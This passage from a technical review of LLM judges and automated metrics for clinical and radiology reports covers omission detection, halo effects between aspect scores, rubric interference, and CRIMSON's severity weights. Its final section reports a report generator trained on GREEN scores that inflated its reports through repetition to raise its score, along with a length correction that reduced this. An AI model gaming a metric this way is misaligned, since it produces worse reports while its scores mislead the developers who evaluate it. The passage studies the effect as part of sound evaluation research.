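The thresholds also didn't carry over to real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from their census of commercial products, of which 87 had a confirmed omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% of the 87 and 44.2% of the others. Some of the other notes that were flagged may have real omissions that the census missed. With a new threshold chosen on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the 87 and 5.2% of the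 others.

Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and their pipeline works much like the procedure that built the test, so the test could favor it. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and a simple judge disagreed, without knowing which result came from which, and sided with the pipeline every time. But that physician co-wrote the paper, and no independent clinicians have labeled the omissions. A cruder fact-by-fact check provides better evidence. It used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, and it also ranked omissions well (0.82).

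### Deciding which gaps matter

The pipeline's rule depends on which facts are critical, and models don't agree on this by default. Two models that graded the importance of the same details had a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, another pair reached 0.66, although on a different set of details. When the physician regraded ten facts that had triggered the rule, all ten seemed clinically relevant, but only one seemed critical at first and six did after a closer look at the context.

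DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, studied this problem in answers to patients' questions. They tested three rubrics:

- a 3-point rating of how significant the missing content is
- a 5-point rating of how much harm it could do
- a checklist of points specific to the question

Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 Mini each applied all three. The area under the curve, the chance that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, was between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers.

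Adding worked examples to the prompt made the judges flag many more answers. For Llama with the 3-point rating on HealthBench, F1 for incomplete answers rose from 0.07 to 0.61. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to a shift in the threshold, because the area under the curve stayed flat. It did stay flat for most of their judges, but for this one it rose from 0.53 to 0.63.

The labels for the two datasets aren't equally trustworthy. In MedExpert, clinicians marked the omissions in 540 answers, and no judge scored above 0.56. For HealthBench, GPT-4.1 graded each of the 1,281 answers against physicians' criteria, and an answer counted as complete if it met 75% of them. DeLucia and colleagues excluded the checklist results on HealthBench because the labels came from the same criteria.

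Even when a judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons often differed. Their main concerns matched in 24.6% of such cases, overlapped partly in 45.2% and differed entirely in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge's feedback was that the answer lacked a list of symptoms and conditions that should make her stop. A program that rewrote the answer from the judge's feedback would have left out the clinician's warning.

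When the judges disagreed with clinicians, they sometimes flagged complete answers as incomplete and sometimes passed incomplete ones. Depending on the rubric, 50% to 81% of the false alarms concerned gaps that clinicians considered inessential. For 49% to 77% of the incomplete answers that passed, the judges' explanations did not mention what the clinician had found missing. GPT-5 Mini classified all these explanations after seeing a few hand-labeled examples, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

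### Checking a report against the image

In radiology, the X-ray itself can also show what a report should contain. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) introduced a metric that needs no reference report, so it can detect a finding that both the radiologist and the program left out.

A vision-language model estimates the probability $I$ that each of 69 findings is present in the image. A second model reads the report and records whether it asserts, denies or doesn't mention each finding. The score for a finding is

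$$s = \begin{cases} I - \tfrac{3}{4} & \text{asserted} \\ \tfrac{1}{4} - I & \text{denied} \\ 0 & \text{not mentioned} \end{cases}$$

If $I$ is 0.95, a report scores 0.20 for asserting the finding, 0 for omitting it, and −0.70 for denying it. RadRef weights these scores by the image model's confidence and by each finding's relevance to the reason for the scan, then divides the total by roughly the best score possible for that image.

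A report that omits a finding therefore loses only the credit it could have earned for mentioning it, which may be very little. In Schwartz and colleagues' worked example, the image model gave a pleural effusion a probability of 0.80. The radiologist's report mentioned the effusion and MAIRA-2's didn't, but this accounted for only 0.01 of the difference between their final scores of 0.20 and 0.04.

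Schwartz and colleagues compared pairs of ReXVal reports on the same X-ray. For each kind of error, they measured how often each metric gave a better score to the report with fewer such errors, excluding ties.

| Metric | False findings | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| RadFact | 76.9% | 55.8% |
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 68.7% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| CheXbert F1 | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| RadRef | 69.8% | 70.2% |

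RadRef's small lead over GREEN and CRIMSON on omissions could be due to chance. But it matched them without using the radiologist's report, which a hospital won't have when a draft first appears. RadFact was among the best on false findings but was not clearly better than guessing on omissions.

The results were weaker on 100 reports written by two current models. When Schwartz and colleagues ranked these reports by number of omissions, RadRef agreed with one radiologist on 64.1% of pairs and with the other on 53.0%. BLEU, which counts shared words, agreed on 63.4% and 53.5%, so checking the image gave no visible advantage. The two radiologists agreed on about 64% of pairs.

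RadRef doesn't check a finding's side, severity or change over time, and it can't detect that a finding is missing unless the finding is on its list. When Schwartz and colleagues replaced its list of 69 findings with 62 terms from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, agreement on omissions in ReXVal fell from 70.2% to 55.7%.

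## Checking that aspect scores measure different things

If a judge's scores on ten aspects of a report always rise and fall together, nine of them give the developer no new information. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reported a similar pattern in Arena-Hard Auto, a general chatbot benchmark, where judges' scores on different criteria had correlations above 0.93.

Scores on different aspects may correlate because of a halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of a text influences its scores on separate aspects. Another possible cause is vague definitions, such as ReEvalMed's, under which a wrong diameter fits both size and description. The scores may also be correct, since a program that writes weak reports often gets several things wrong at once, and even perfect scores for size and description would then correlate.

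### Why correlation isn't enough

Suppose a judge's scores for size and description correlate perfectly across a set of reports. To find out why, a researcher takes a report that scored 5 on each of size, description and negation, changes a diameter to a wrong value, and has the judge score it again. A perfect judge would now give it 2 for size.

| Cause of the correlation | Correlation of size and description | New size score | New description score | New negation score |
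|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halo | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Overlapping definitions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Weak reports are weak in several ways | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The correlation is the same in every row, but the new scores differ. With $q_a$ for the score a text deserves on aspect $a$, $\bar{q}$ for the average over all $k$ aspects, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the halo, a simple model of the judge's score is

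$$s_a = (1-\lambda)\,q_a + \lambda\,\bar{q}$$

The first row has $\lambda = 1$, so every aspect gets the average, (2 + 5 + 5)/3 = 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores would be 3, 4.5 and 4.5. If there are $k$ aspects, an error that lowers the deserved score on one by $d$ lowers each of the others by $\lambda d/k$. With ten aspects and $\lambda = 0.5$, a 3-point error lowers each of the other scores by only 0.15 points, so the halo can be hard to see in any single score.

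Two aspects can be different even when their scores correlate. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* applied factor analysis, which groups scores that vary together, to physicians' PDSQI-9 ratings. "Organized", "cited" and "succinct" fell into one group, with loadings (correlations with whatever the group has in common) of 0.81, 0.73 and 0.65. "Useful" belonged to it more weakly. But a summary can be well organized and cite nothing. The grouping may come from how the researchers made the summaries. Half came from two weaker models that they had told to make mistakes, so the same summaries could lack citations and be badly organized. A developer who merged "organized" and "cited" because of this correlation would no longer notice a well-organized summary without sources.

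Agreement with experts on each aspect also doesn't show that the aspect scores measure different things. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, studied judges of writing by language learners. Human scores for each aspect correlated strongly with their overall scores. A model prompted for an overall score therefore also agreed well with the humans on each aspect, in some cases better than the same model prompted for that aspect.

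### Eighteen changes, each aimed at one aspect

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found that GPT-3.5's scores for different aspects of news summaries correlated with each other much more than human ratings did. They then made deliberate changes to the text to separate the causes of this correlation.

They then defined 11 aspects, some of which contain others. Grammaticality is part of fluency, for example, so a spelling mistake should lower both. They designed 18 kinds of change, each meant to affect one aspect and any broader aspect that includes it. GPT-4 applied these changes to 1,000 texts, and forty annotators checked a sample. When given detailed definitions, the annotators agreed with the design 94.4% of the time about which aspects a change should affect.

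The table gives the average fall in GPT-3.5's scores for five of the changes.

| Planted change | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
| Reversed negation | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Added unsupported detail | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
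| Deleted sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

A conflicting fact lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, although it doesn't make a sentence ungrammatical. Spelling mistakes lowered the non-contradiction score by 1.22, twice as much as a reversed negation did, so a developer using that score would have worried more about spelling than about reversed meaning. Deleting a sentence hardly changed any score, including the one for informativeness.

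Vague definitions don't explain most of this. GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same way whether the prompt defined an aspect in detail or only named it, and a similar pattern remained when Hu and colleagues left the criterion out. However, shorter definitions made scores for different aspects somewhat more alike. Telling the judge to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Having it list the problems first or check its own answer afterwards didn't reliably help either.

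GPT-4 detected the intended changes better than GPT-3.5 but was worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Both models are now several generations old and none of the texts were medical, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method still works with any judge.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test of this kind, with seven judges in four domains. Human annotators decided which way each small edit should move the verdict. The judges averaged 0.945 for stability when only the register changed, but 0.319 for responding when the meaning changed. They detected edits that broadened a claim, but largely missed edits that made a claim more certain. In a radiology report, changing "may represent pneumonia" to "represents pneumonia" would be an error of the second kind.

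### Measuring halo in essay judges

Education researchers have studied halo in human graders for decades, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied their methods to language models. Twelve models graded 2,377 student essays, 1,400 in English and 977 in Portuguese. The Portuguese essays were practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and the models scored each one on five competencies in a single call.

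To allow for real differences between essays, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the difference between the actual score and the prediction. If $r_{ja}$ stands for judge $j$'s standardized residuals on competency $a$, then

$$\text{halo}_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{a<b} \text{corr}(r_{ja}, r_{jb})$$

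where the sum runs over the ten pairs of competencies. A judge that likes an essay more than the model predicts, and raises all five scores because of it, has five positive residuals for that essay. If it does this often, in either direction, the residuals correlate.

Sunkavalli first compared the judges' halo on the Portuguese essays with that of trained human raters on two sets of English essays, which had different competencies and rubrics. When the judges later scored the same English essays on the same traits as the humans, the result reversed.

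| Comparison | Model judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and rubrics | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Same essays, first set | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, second set | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the first comparison, the judges' mean exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.15 by just over the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. In the second, no judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison came after the first result was known.

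The human figures rose sharply between the two comparisons, although the humans' scores hadn't changed. A likely reason is that the essay's "overall quality" is estimated from the raters' scores. With only two humans in the model, the estimate includes much of their general impression, so little of it remains in the residuals. With eleven model judges added, the estimate mostly reflects the judges' scores, and the humans' departures from it look like halo. This also means the method can't detect a halo that all the judges share, so the second comparison may understate their halo. Testing with a planted change avoids this problem because it doesn't require estimating overall quality.

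Sunkavalli also tested a remedy by having six of the cheaper judges score 125 Portuguese student essays again, with a separate call for each competency. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. Some of that drop may come from noise, since random variation is independent across separate calls and lowers correlations by itself. Whether separate calls would reduce halo as much in judgments of clinical text is untested.

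A language model that gives several scores in one answer writes them in sequence, so earlier scores can influence later ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that a high score on one attribute raised the next score by more than the texts justified. Changing the position of coherence among four attributes also affected how the judge scored it.

### Criteria that interfere with each other

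Judging several criteria together can change verdicts in ways that halo doesn't explain. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and measures it with four tests. Each keeps the conversation and the criterion of interest fixed and changes the criteria around it:

- Expansion compares the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict when the judge gets the full list.
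- Subsetting compares a short list with a longer one that contains it.
- Reordering shuffles the list.
- Noise injection adds criteria from unrelated conversations.

On HealthBench, which has a separate list of criteria for each conversation, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on every criterion for only 36% of samples when it judged the criteria both separately and together. For individual criteria, 88.7% of the verdicts matched. If ten criteria each matched independently with that probability, all ten would match about 30% of the time, so 36% is roughly what scattered changes would produce. Even so, changes in 11% of verdicts are enough to matter when two systems differ by a few points.

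Interference between criteria grew as more of them were judged together. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions whose answers are scored from 0 to 4 on each criterion, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. When irrelevant criteria were added, only 20% of samples kept the same scores on all criteria. In one example from another dataset, joint judging raised a comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered a factuality score from 3 to 2. Interference can therefore push scores apart, whereas a halo effect would pull them together, so a low correlation between aspects doesn't prove that the judge assessed them independently.

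The proposed remedy trains the judge on its own verdicts from judging each criterion separately. The model first judges all the criteria together, and a program cuts its answer into one passage per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the model then reads each passage with only that criterion in the prompt and assigns probabilities to the passage's words. Training moves the first model's probabilities toward the copy's, while a second term in the objective preserves the verdicts and formatting. The method needs no human labels. The table shows the share of samples on which separate and joint judging matched fully.

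| Judge | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after | ResearchQA, before | ResearchQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 34% | 22% | 59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 38% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 36% | 25% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 18% | 12% | 34% |

Training did not improve the largest judge's performance on HealthBench. A version of Qwen3-14B trained only on ResearchQA also stayed at 34% on that benchmark. In early results, models that reason before answering had smaller gains.

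Greater consistency didn't always mean better verdicts. After training, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts on HealthBench agreed with GPT-4.1's less often than before (73.1% against 77.3%). Before training, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when judging jointly than separately, while the two larger models had agreed with it more often when judging separately. GPT-4.1's verdicts can't replace a clinician's, but these results are a reason not to assume that separate verdicts are the correct ones.

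*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that gave one overall score with judges that scored each trait separately and combined the results. Scoring traits separately improved agreement with human scores for all four models tested on one set of essays, but reduced it for three of the four on summaries. GPT-4o-mini's weighted kappa on summaries, for example, fell from 0.33 to 0.09. These figures describe the combined score, not the individual traits, but a developer should still compare separate and joint calls with expert judgments before choosing.

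### Verdicts that follow the wording of the criterion

Scores on two aspects can also differ for a reason unrelated to the text being scored. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had the small model Qwen2.5-7B judge four other models' answers on HealthBench. They trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the wording of each criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "met" and "not met" criteria, was between 80% and 88%, where guessing gives 50%.

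A classifier could predict verdicts from the wording of the criteria even if the judge were perfect. If most answers fail to name an exact dose, the criterion "names the correct dose" will usually be unmet, and the classifier can learn that from the wording. One way to check would be to train the same classifier on clinicians' verdicts. If it predicted them as well as it predicted the judge's, the difficulty of the criteria would probably explain the result.

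Bagaria and colleagues tried two reversals. In the first, another model wrote one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge gave the correct verdict on both answers in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and the wrong verdict on both in 17.8%. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs.

In the second test, the researchers kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have switched the verdict between "met" and "not met". The verdict switched for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. For 82% of Gemma's answers, the judge marked both the criterion and its opposite "not met". Some of the reversed criteria may have been poor opposites, although the researchers inspected them, and a larger judge would probably do better. The test is easy enough to run on any judge. For a radiology rubric, the pair could be "states that there is a pleural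 effusion" and "states that there is no pleural effusion", tested on reports that clearly say one or the other.

### Different judges, same mistakes

A second judge is a useful check on the first only if they make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with Jev, which returns only probabilities, and three conventional judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They used human-labeled essays, dialogues, answers and chatbot replies from seven benchmarks, including HealthBench.

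Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident on each of seven sets with graded ratings. The three other judges gave 252 verdicts on those items, and 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. The rate expected by chance was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that same answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. A second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider, had 86.5% of its confident errors repeated, against 47.9% expected.

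The pattern barely changed when the judges were given the whole rubric at once, used more reasoning or were more expensive models. Scoring each aspect in a separate call therefore doesn't make different judges' errors independent, even if it reduces halo effects within one judge. The median verdict of several judges was also not clearly better than the best single judge's verdict.

Some of these "errors" are debatable. On items rated by several people, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The human raters may also have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. Even then, agreement between judges would show only that they interpreted the instructions the same way.

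Judges from different companies disagree more than judges from the same one. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), five open models disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after adjusting for how each used the scale. But mixing families didn't reduce the number of judges needed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may miss errors in GPT-generated clinical text because both models overlook the same things. It makes sense to choose a judge from a different family than the system it evaluates, but planted errors are still needed to find mistakes that all the judges make.

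### A procedure for separating or merging aspects

A developer can combine these tests in one check before relying on aspect scores:

1. Use one call per aspect, with only that aspect's definition in the prompt. Compare these scores with joint scores on reports that clinicians have judged.
2. If separate calls cost too much or agree less well with the clinicians, judge jointly but shuffle the order of the aspects for each report.
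3. Plant an error in one aspect at a time, together with a harmless edit of the same size, and score every version on every aspect.
4. Have clinicians mark, without seeing the scores, which aspects each error should affect.

With 60 reports and six aspects, the third step produces 720 edited versions and takes 4,320 separate calls. For each pair of aspects, the developer can then calculate

$$L_{ab} = \text{average of } (N_b - H_b)$$

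where $H_b$ is the score on aspect $b$ after a harmful error in aspect $a$, and $N_b$ is the score after the matching harmless edit. $L_{aa}$ should be large, and $L_{ab}$ should be near 0 unless the clinicians expect an effect on $b$.

If an error in size lowers every score, the judge probably has a halo effect. If it lowers only the size and description scores, the definitions of those two aspects probably overlap and need rewriting before another test. If $L_{aa}$ is near 0, the judge can't detect that kind of error, and merging the aspect with another would only hide the problem. The test also needs repeating when the judge model changes. In Sunkavalli's audit, one version update shifted essay scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

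The developer can consider merging two aspects if errors in either one still lower both scores about equally after their definitions have been rewritten. Hu and colleagues' results met this condition in only one direction. Conflicting facts lowered non-contradiction and non-hallucination by similar amounts (3.68 and 3.41), but unsupported details lowered non-hallucination by 2.17 and non-contradiction by only 1.18. GPT-3.5's scores therefore partly distinguished the two aspects, and merging them would have lost that distinction. If size errors and description errors each lower both scores about equally, the developer can report size and description as one aspect and give it a single weight in any total, so that one wrong diameter doesn't count twice.

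## Changing the scoring rule to fix a blind spot

How to fix a metric depends on why it misses an error. Giving wrong locations ten times the weight would not improve CheXbert F1, because its labels don't record which side a finding is on. Testing a metric on text with planted errors usually narrows down the cause.

| Test result | Likely cause | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score doesn't change at all | The metric never extracts the aspect | Add a field for it | Record the side of each CheXbert finding |
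| The score falls, but only slightly | Correct findings outweigh the error | Weight errors by severity | Make a missed pneumothorax cost more than a missed rib variant |
| Harmless edits lower the score too | The judge is too strict | Show the judge harmless examples | Label "basal" for "basilar" as insignificant |
| False statements lower the score, but deletions don't | The metric only checks what the candidate contains | List the facts in the source and look for each one in the candidate | Check a visit note for every critical fact in the transcript |

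For the first repair, Gero, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Structuring Improves LLM-Based Evaluation of Clinical Text Summaries*, split the evaluation of a summary into simple structuring and scoring tasks for a language model, which brought the scores closer to human annotations. The model also returns a short span of text with each result, so a person can check it. Cho, Jang and colleagues, in *CREPE*, trained a small model on 32,000 synthetic pairs of reports to predict the number of errors in each of six categories. It reached a tau correlation of 0.786 with radiologists' counts on ReXVal. A developer could add a seventh category to such a model, but would need labeled examples of that error.

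A developer can add harmless examples to a judge's prompt or, as Lu and colleagues did when retraining on synthetic pairs, to its training data. Either method may make the judge too tolerant, so the developer has to remeasure both discrimination and robustness.

### How CRIMSON scores a report

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, March 2026) combines new fields with severity weights in a metric for chest X-ray reports. A language model, GPT-5.2, lists the abnormal findings in the reference and the candidate and weights each one. It ignores normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they write down.

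| Significance | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax (trapped air pressing on the heart and lungs) |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib, correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related changes in the spine |

The weight can depend on the patient's age and the reason for the scan. Calcium in the aorta is expected in a 75-year-old and gets a weight of 0, but in a 25-year-old it may be actionable and get 0.5.

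If a finding appears in both reports, the model compares eight attributes: location, severity, description, measurement, certainty, change over time, and whether the diagnosis goes too far or not far enough. Each significant error, such as naming the wrong lung, has a penalty of 0.5, while negligible errors, such as writing "small" instead of "tiny", have none.

A difference in size is significant if it exceeds 2 mm for lung nodules under 6 mm, or 4 mm for larger ones. Reporting a 4 mm nodule as 7 mm therefore counts as an error, but reporting a 7 mm nodule as 10 mm doesn't, even though it could change the patient's follow-up. RadMatch, the metric from Corbière and colleagues, treats a size error as major if it crosses a threshold used in nodule guidelines, such as 8 mm.

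A matched finding with weight $w_i$ and total attribute penalty $E_i$ earns partial credit. With $C$ for the total credit, $F$ for the total weight of invented findings and $W$ for the total weight of the reference's findings, the score is

$$C = \sum_{i} w_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{w_i + E_i}, \qquad S = \frac{C - F}{W}$$

If $S$ is negative, CRIMSON replaces it with $-A/(1+A)$, where $A = F - C$, so that the score never falls below −1.

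Suppose the reference has an urgent pneumothorax (1.0) and an actionable nodule (0.5), so $W$ is 1.5.

| Candidate | $C$ | $F$ | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both findings correct | 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both findings, pneumothorax on the wrong side | 1.17 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Misses only the nodule | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Misses only the pneumothorax | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Both findings correct, plus an invented urgent one | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
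| Normal report | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Misses both and invents an urgent finding | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |

The third and fourth candidates each have one omission, and GREEN would score both 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. CRIMSON gives them clearly different scores. It also penalizes an invented finding as much as a missed one of equal weight, whereas GREEN penalizes omissions more.

The score for the wrong-sided pneumothorax is harder to defend. The error could lead a doctor to put a drain into the healthy side of the chest, yet the candidate that makes it scores higher than the one that misses a nodule. Baharoon and colleagues argue that a finding with a wrong detail still draws the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. That is reasonable if the radiologist checks every draft against the image, but much less so if they only glance at some drafts.

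### The zero point

A normal report scores 0 whenever the reference has a finding with nonzero weight. Baharoon and colleagues set the zero point there because they assume a radiologist starts from a normal template and adds the abnormal findings. A draft with a negative score would probably take more work to correct than the template.

Under the changed rule, a normal report scores 1 when the reference has no weighted findings. This makes averages harder to interpret. If 60 of 100 patients are normal, a program that ignores the images and always writes a normal report averages 0.60. A system's average therefore needs to be read alongside that program's average, particularly on collections with many normal patients, such as IU-Xray.

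The rule is also much stricter on reports for normal patients. Adding one invented finding of weight 0.25 lowers the score of the perfect report in the example from 1 to 0.83, but lowers the score of a correct normal report from 1 to −0.20.

### Agreement with radiologists

Baharoon and colleagues compared several scores with radiologists' counts of significant errors in ReXVal, separately for each of its four sets of 50 retrieved candidates. The table gives Kendall's tau, with the sign set so that higher is better.

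| Score | CheXbert set | BERTScore set | RadGraph set | BLEU set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| CRIMSON | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| GREEN's error count | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| CRIMSON's error count, unweighted | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| CRIMSON's error count, weighted | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

CRIMSON's normalized score beats GREEN's on only two of the four sets. The weighted error count beats the normalized score on all four, although GREEN's plain count slightly beats the weighted one on the BLEU set. Much of the improvement comes from counting errors instead of dividing by the reference's findings. Adding the weights raises tau by another 0.04 to 0.08, but with 50 reports per set the confidence intervals overlap.

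ReXVal also can't show whether the weights have the right proportions. It counts each significant error as one, so a missed pneumothorax adds no more to the radiologists' total than a missed nodule. The weighted count may do better simply because it gives benign discrepancies a weight of 0.

Ratings of overall quality are a better test of proportions, and Baharoon and colleagues collected them in a dataset called RadPref. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated two candidate reports for each of 100 reference reports, on a scale from 1 to 5. A metric is judged by how well the difference between its scores for the two candidates follows the difference between their ratings. CRIMSON did best of the metrics Baharoon and colleagues compared. When Corbière and colleagues reran it, they got a tau of 0.64 and a Pearson correlation of 0.82, in line with the published results.

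According to Corbière and colleagues, every pair in the released data has one report by MedGemma and one by a GPT model. CRIMSON's judge is also a GPT model, which could bias the comparison.

Baharoon and colleagues also built RadJudge, a set of 30 cases in ten categories. A metric passes a case if it ranks the candidates in the order three radiologists agreed on. CRIMSON passed all 30, GREEN passed 10 and no other metric passed more than 8. But the same researchers designed both CRIMSON and the cases, and the categories closely follow CRIMSON's features. Two of them are the handling of normal findings and sensitivity to patient context. Every other metric scored 0 out of 3 on patient context, but a metric that never receives the patient's age has little chance of passing such a case. The perfect result confirms that CRIMSON does what its designers intended, but it is weak evidence that radiologists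 elsewhere would prefer its rankings.

Outside tests have been less favorable. Corbière and colleagues measured a tau of 0.23 between CRIMSON and the significant errors in RadEvalExpert, while the candidate's word count alone reached 0.24. On their CT dataset, MetricEval-BodyCT, CRIMSON reached 0.35, second to their own RadMatch (0.45) and close to the agreement between radiologists (0.40). That is a respectable result, since CRIMSON's instructions cover only chest X-rays. Among the numeric metrics that Lu and colleagues tested on ReEvalMed's planted errors, CRIMSON had the best balance.

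CRIMSON's scores also vary when it scores the same reports again. Over five runs, only 62% of ReXVal reports and 19% of the CT reports kept exactly the same score, and the largest change was a full point. The average over a whole dataset hardly changed, with a standard deviation of at most 0.006. CRIMSON is therefore steady enough to compare systems, but a single run is too unreliable for deciding whether to hold back an individual report.

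### What justifies the weights

Baharoon and colleagues adapted the four levels of significance from an earlier framework, with advice from cardiothoracic radiologists. The order of the levels is easy to accept, but the weights also make missing one urgent finding count as much as missing two actionable ones. The researchers don't report testing other weights.

Take a reference with one urgent finding and three actionable ones, for a total weight of 2.5. A candidate that misses only the urgent finding scores 1.5/2.5, or 0.60. A candidate that misses the three actionable findings scores 1/2.5, or 0.40. CRIMSON prefers the report that misses the life-threatening problem, although Baharoon and colleagues write that missing such an abnormality "should dominate the evaluation". With an urgent weight of $u$, the two scores are

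$$\frac{1.5}{u + 1.5} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{u}{u + 1.5}$$

so the order reverses once $u$ exceeds 1.5. Radiologists might disagree about where the weight should be, but a developer can at least ask them how many missed nodules would be as bad as one missed pneumothorax.

Results on RadPref give mixed support for weighting errors. RadMatch, which simply counts errors, had the same tau with the average rating as CRIMSON's weighted score (0.64), but a lower Pearson correlation (0.76 against 0.82). Corbière and colleagues also tried counting only errors on the most urgent findings, and tau fell to 0.45. Few reports contain such errors, so this count leaves many ties, but the radiologists' ratings apparently also reflected less serious errors. RadMatch and CRIMSON extract findings differently, so a cleaner test of weighting would keep CRIMSON's extracted findings and change only the weights.

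Even good weights depend on correct labels. For errors that both CRIMSON and a radiologist found, they agreed on the level of significance 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were between neighboring levels, but a difference of one level can bring back the blind spot. If the judge labels the pneumothorax in the first example as actionable, both findings weigh 0.5, and missing either one again gives a score of 0.50.

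### A new blind spot

Ignoring normal findings is useful because a metric that rewards them can give a high score to a report full of routine statements. But some normal findings are the reason for the scan. After placing a catheter in a large vein near the heart, doctors often order an X-ray partly to check that they haven't punctured the lung. If the reference includes "no pneumothorax" and the candidate omits it, the candidate leaves out a result the doctors ordered the scan to get, but its CRIMSON score doesn't change.

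CRIMSON can still detect a reversed negation. It counts an invented finding if the candidate reports a pneumothorax that the reference rules out, and a missed finding if the candidate rules out one that the patient has. Only a dropped negative goes undetected, because CRIMSON never extracts it, so changing the weights can't help.

The fix is to add another field for negative findings that answer the question in the scan request. CRIMSON already receives that request, so it could keep these findings and still ignore other negatives. RadMatch similarly grades a negative finding according to the question it answers.

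### When the metric becomes a training target

A small flaw in a metric can have a large effect in training, because the model learns to write whatever scores well. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had the report generator CheXagent write four reports for each X-ray and used GREEN to pick the best and the worst. They then trained the model to prefer the best ones. When they chose the training settings by GREEN score, the average report grew from 55.8 words to 140.2, mostly through repetition. The radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words.

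Under GREEN's formula, repetition could raise a report's score. A candidate that matches three findings and misses one scores 3/4. If it states everything twice and the judge counts each match again, it scores 6/7, because the matches double but the omissions don't. Corbière and colleagues found this effect on ReXVal, where duplicating every candidate raised its GREEN score by 0.08 on average.

Hein and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the GREEN score by the candidate's length relative to the reference, whenever the candidate was longer:

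$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\text{relative length},\, 1)}$$

They used the corrected score to choose among training settings, without collecting new preferences, and the growth in report length fell from 2.5 times to 1.23 times. BERTScore was still the better training judge for CheXagent. With the same training method, it raised the average CheXbert score from 47.9 to 53.7, while GREEN raised it to 51.4. For the newer CheXagent-2, GREEN did slightly better. Its reports grew by only 30%, which brought them closer in length to the radiologists' reports, so longer reports are not always a sign of gaming.

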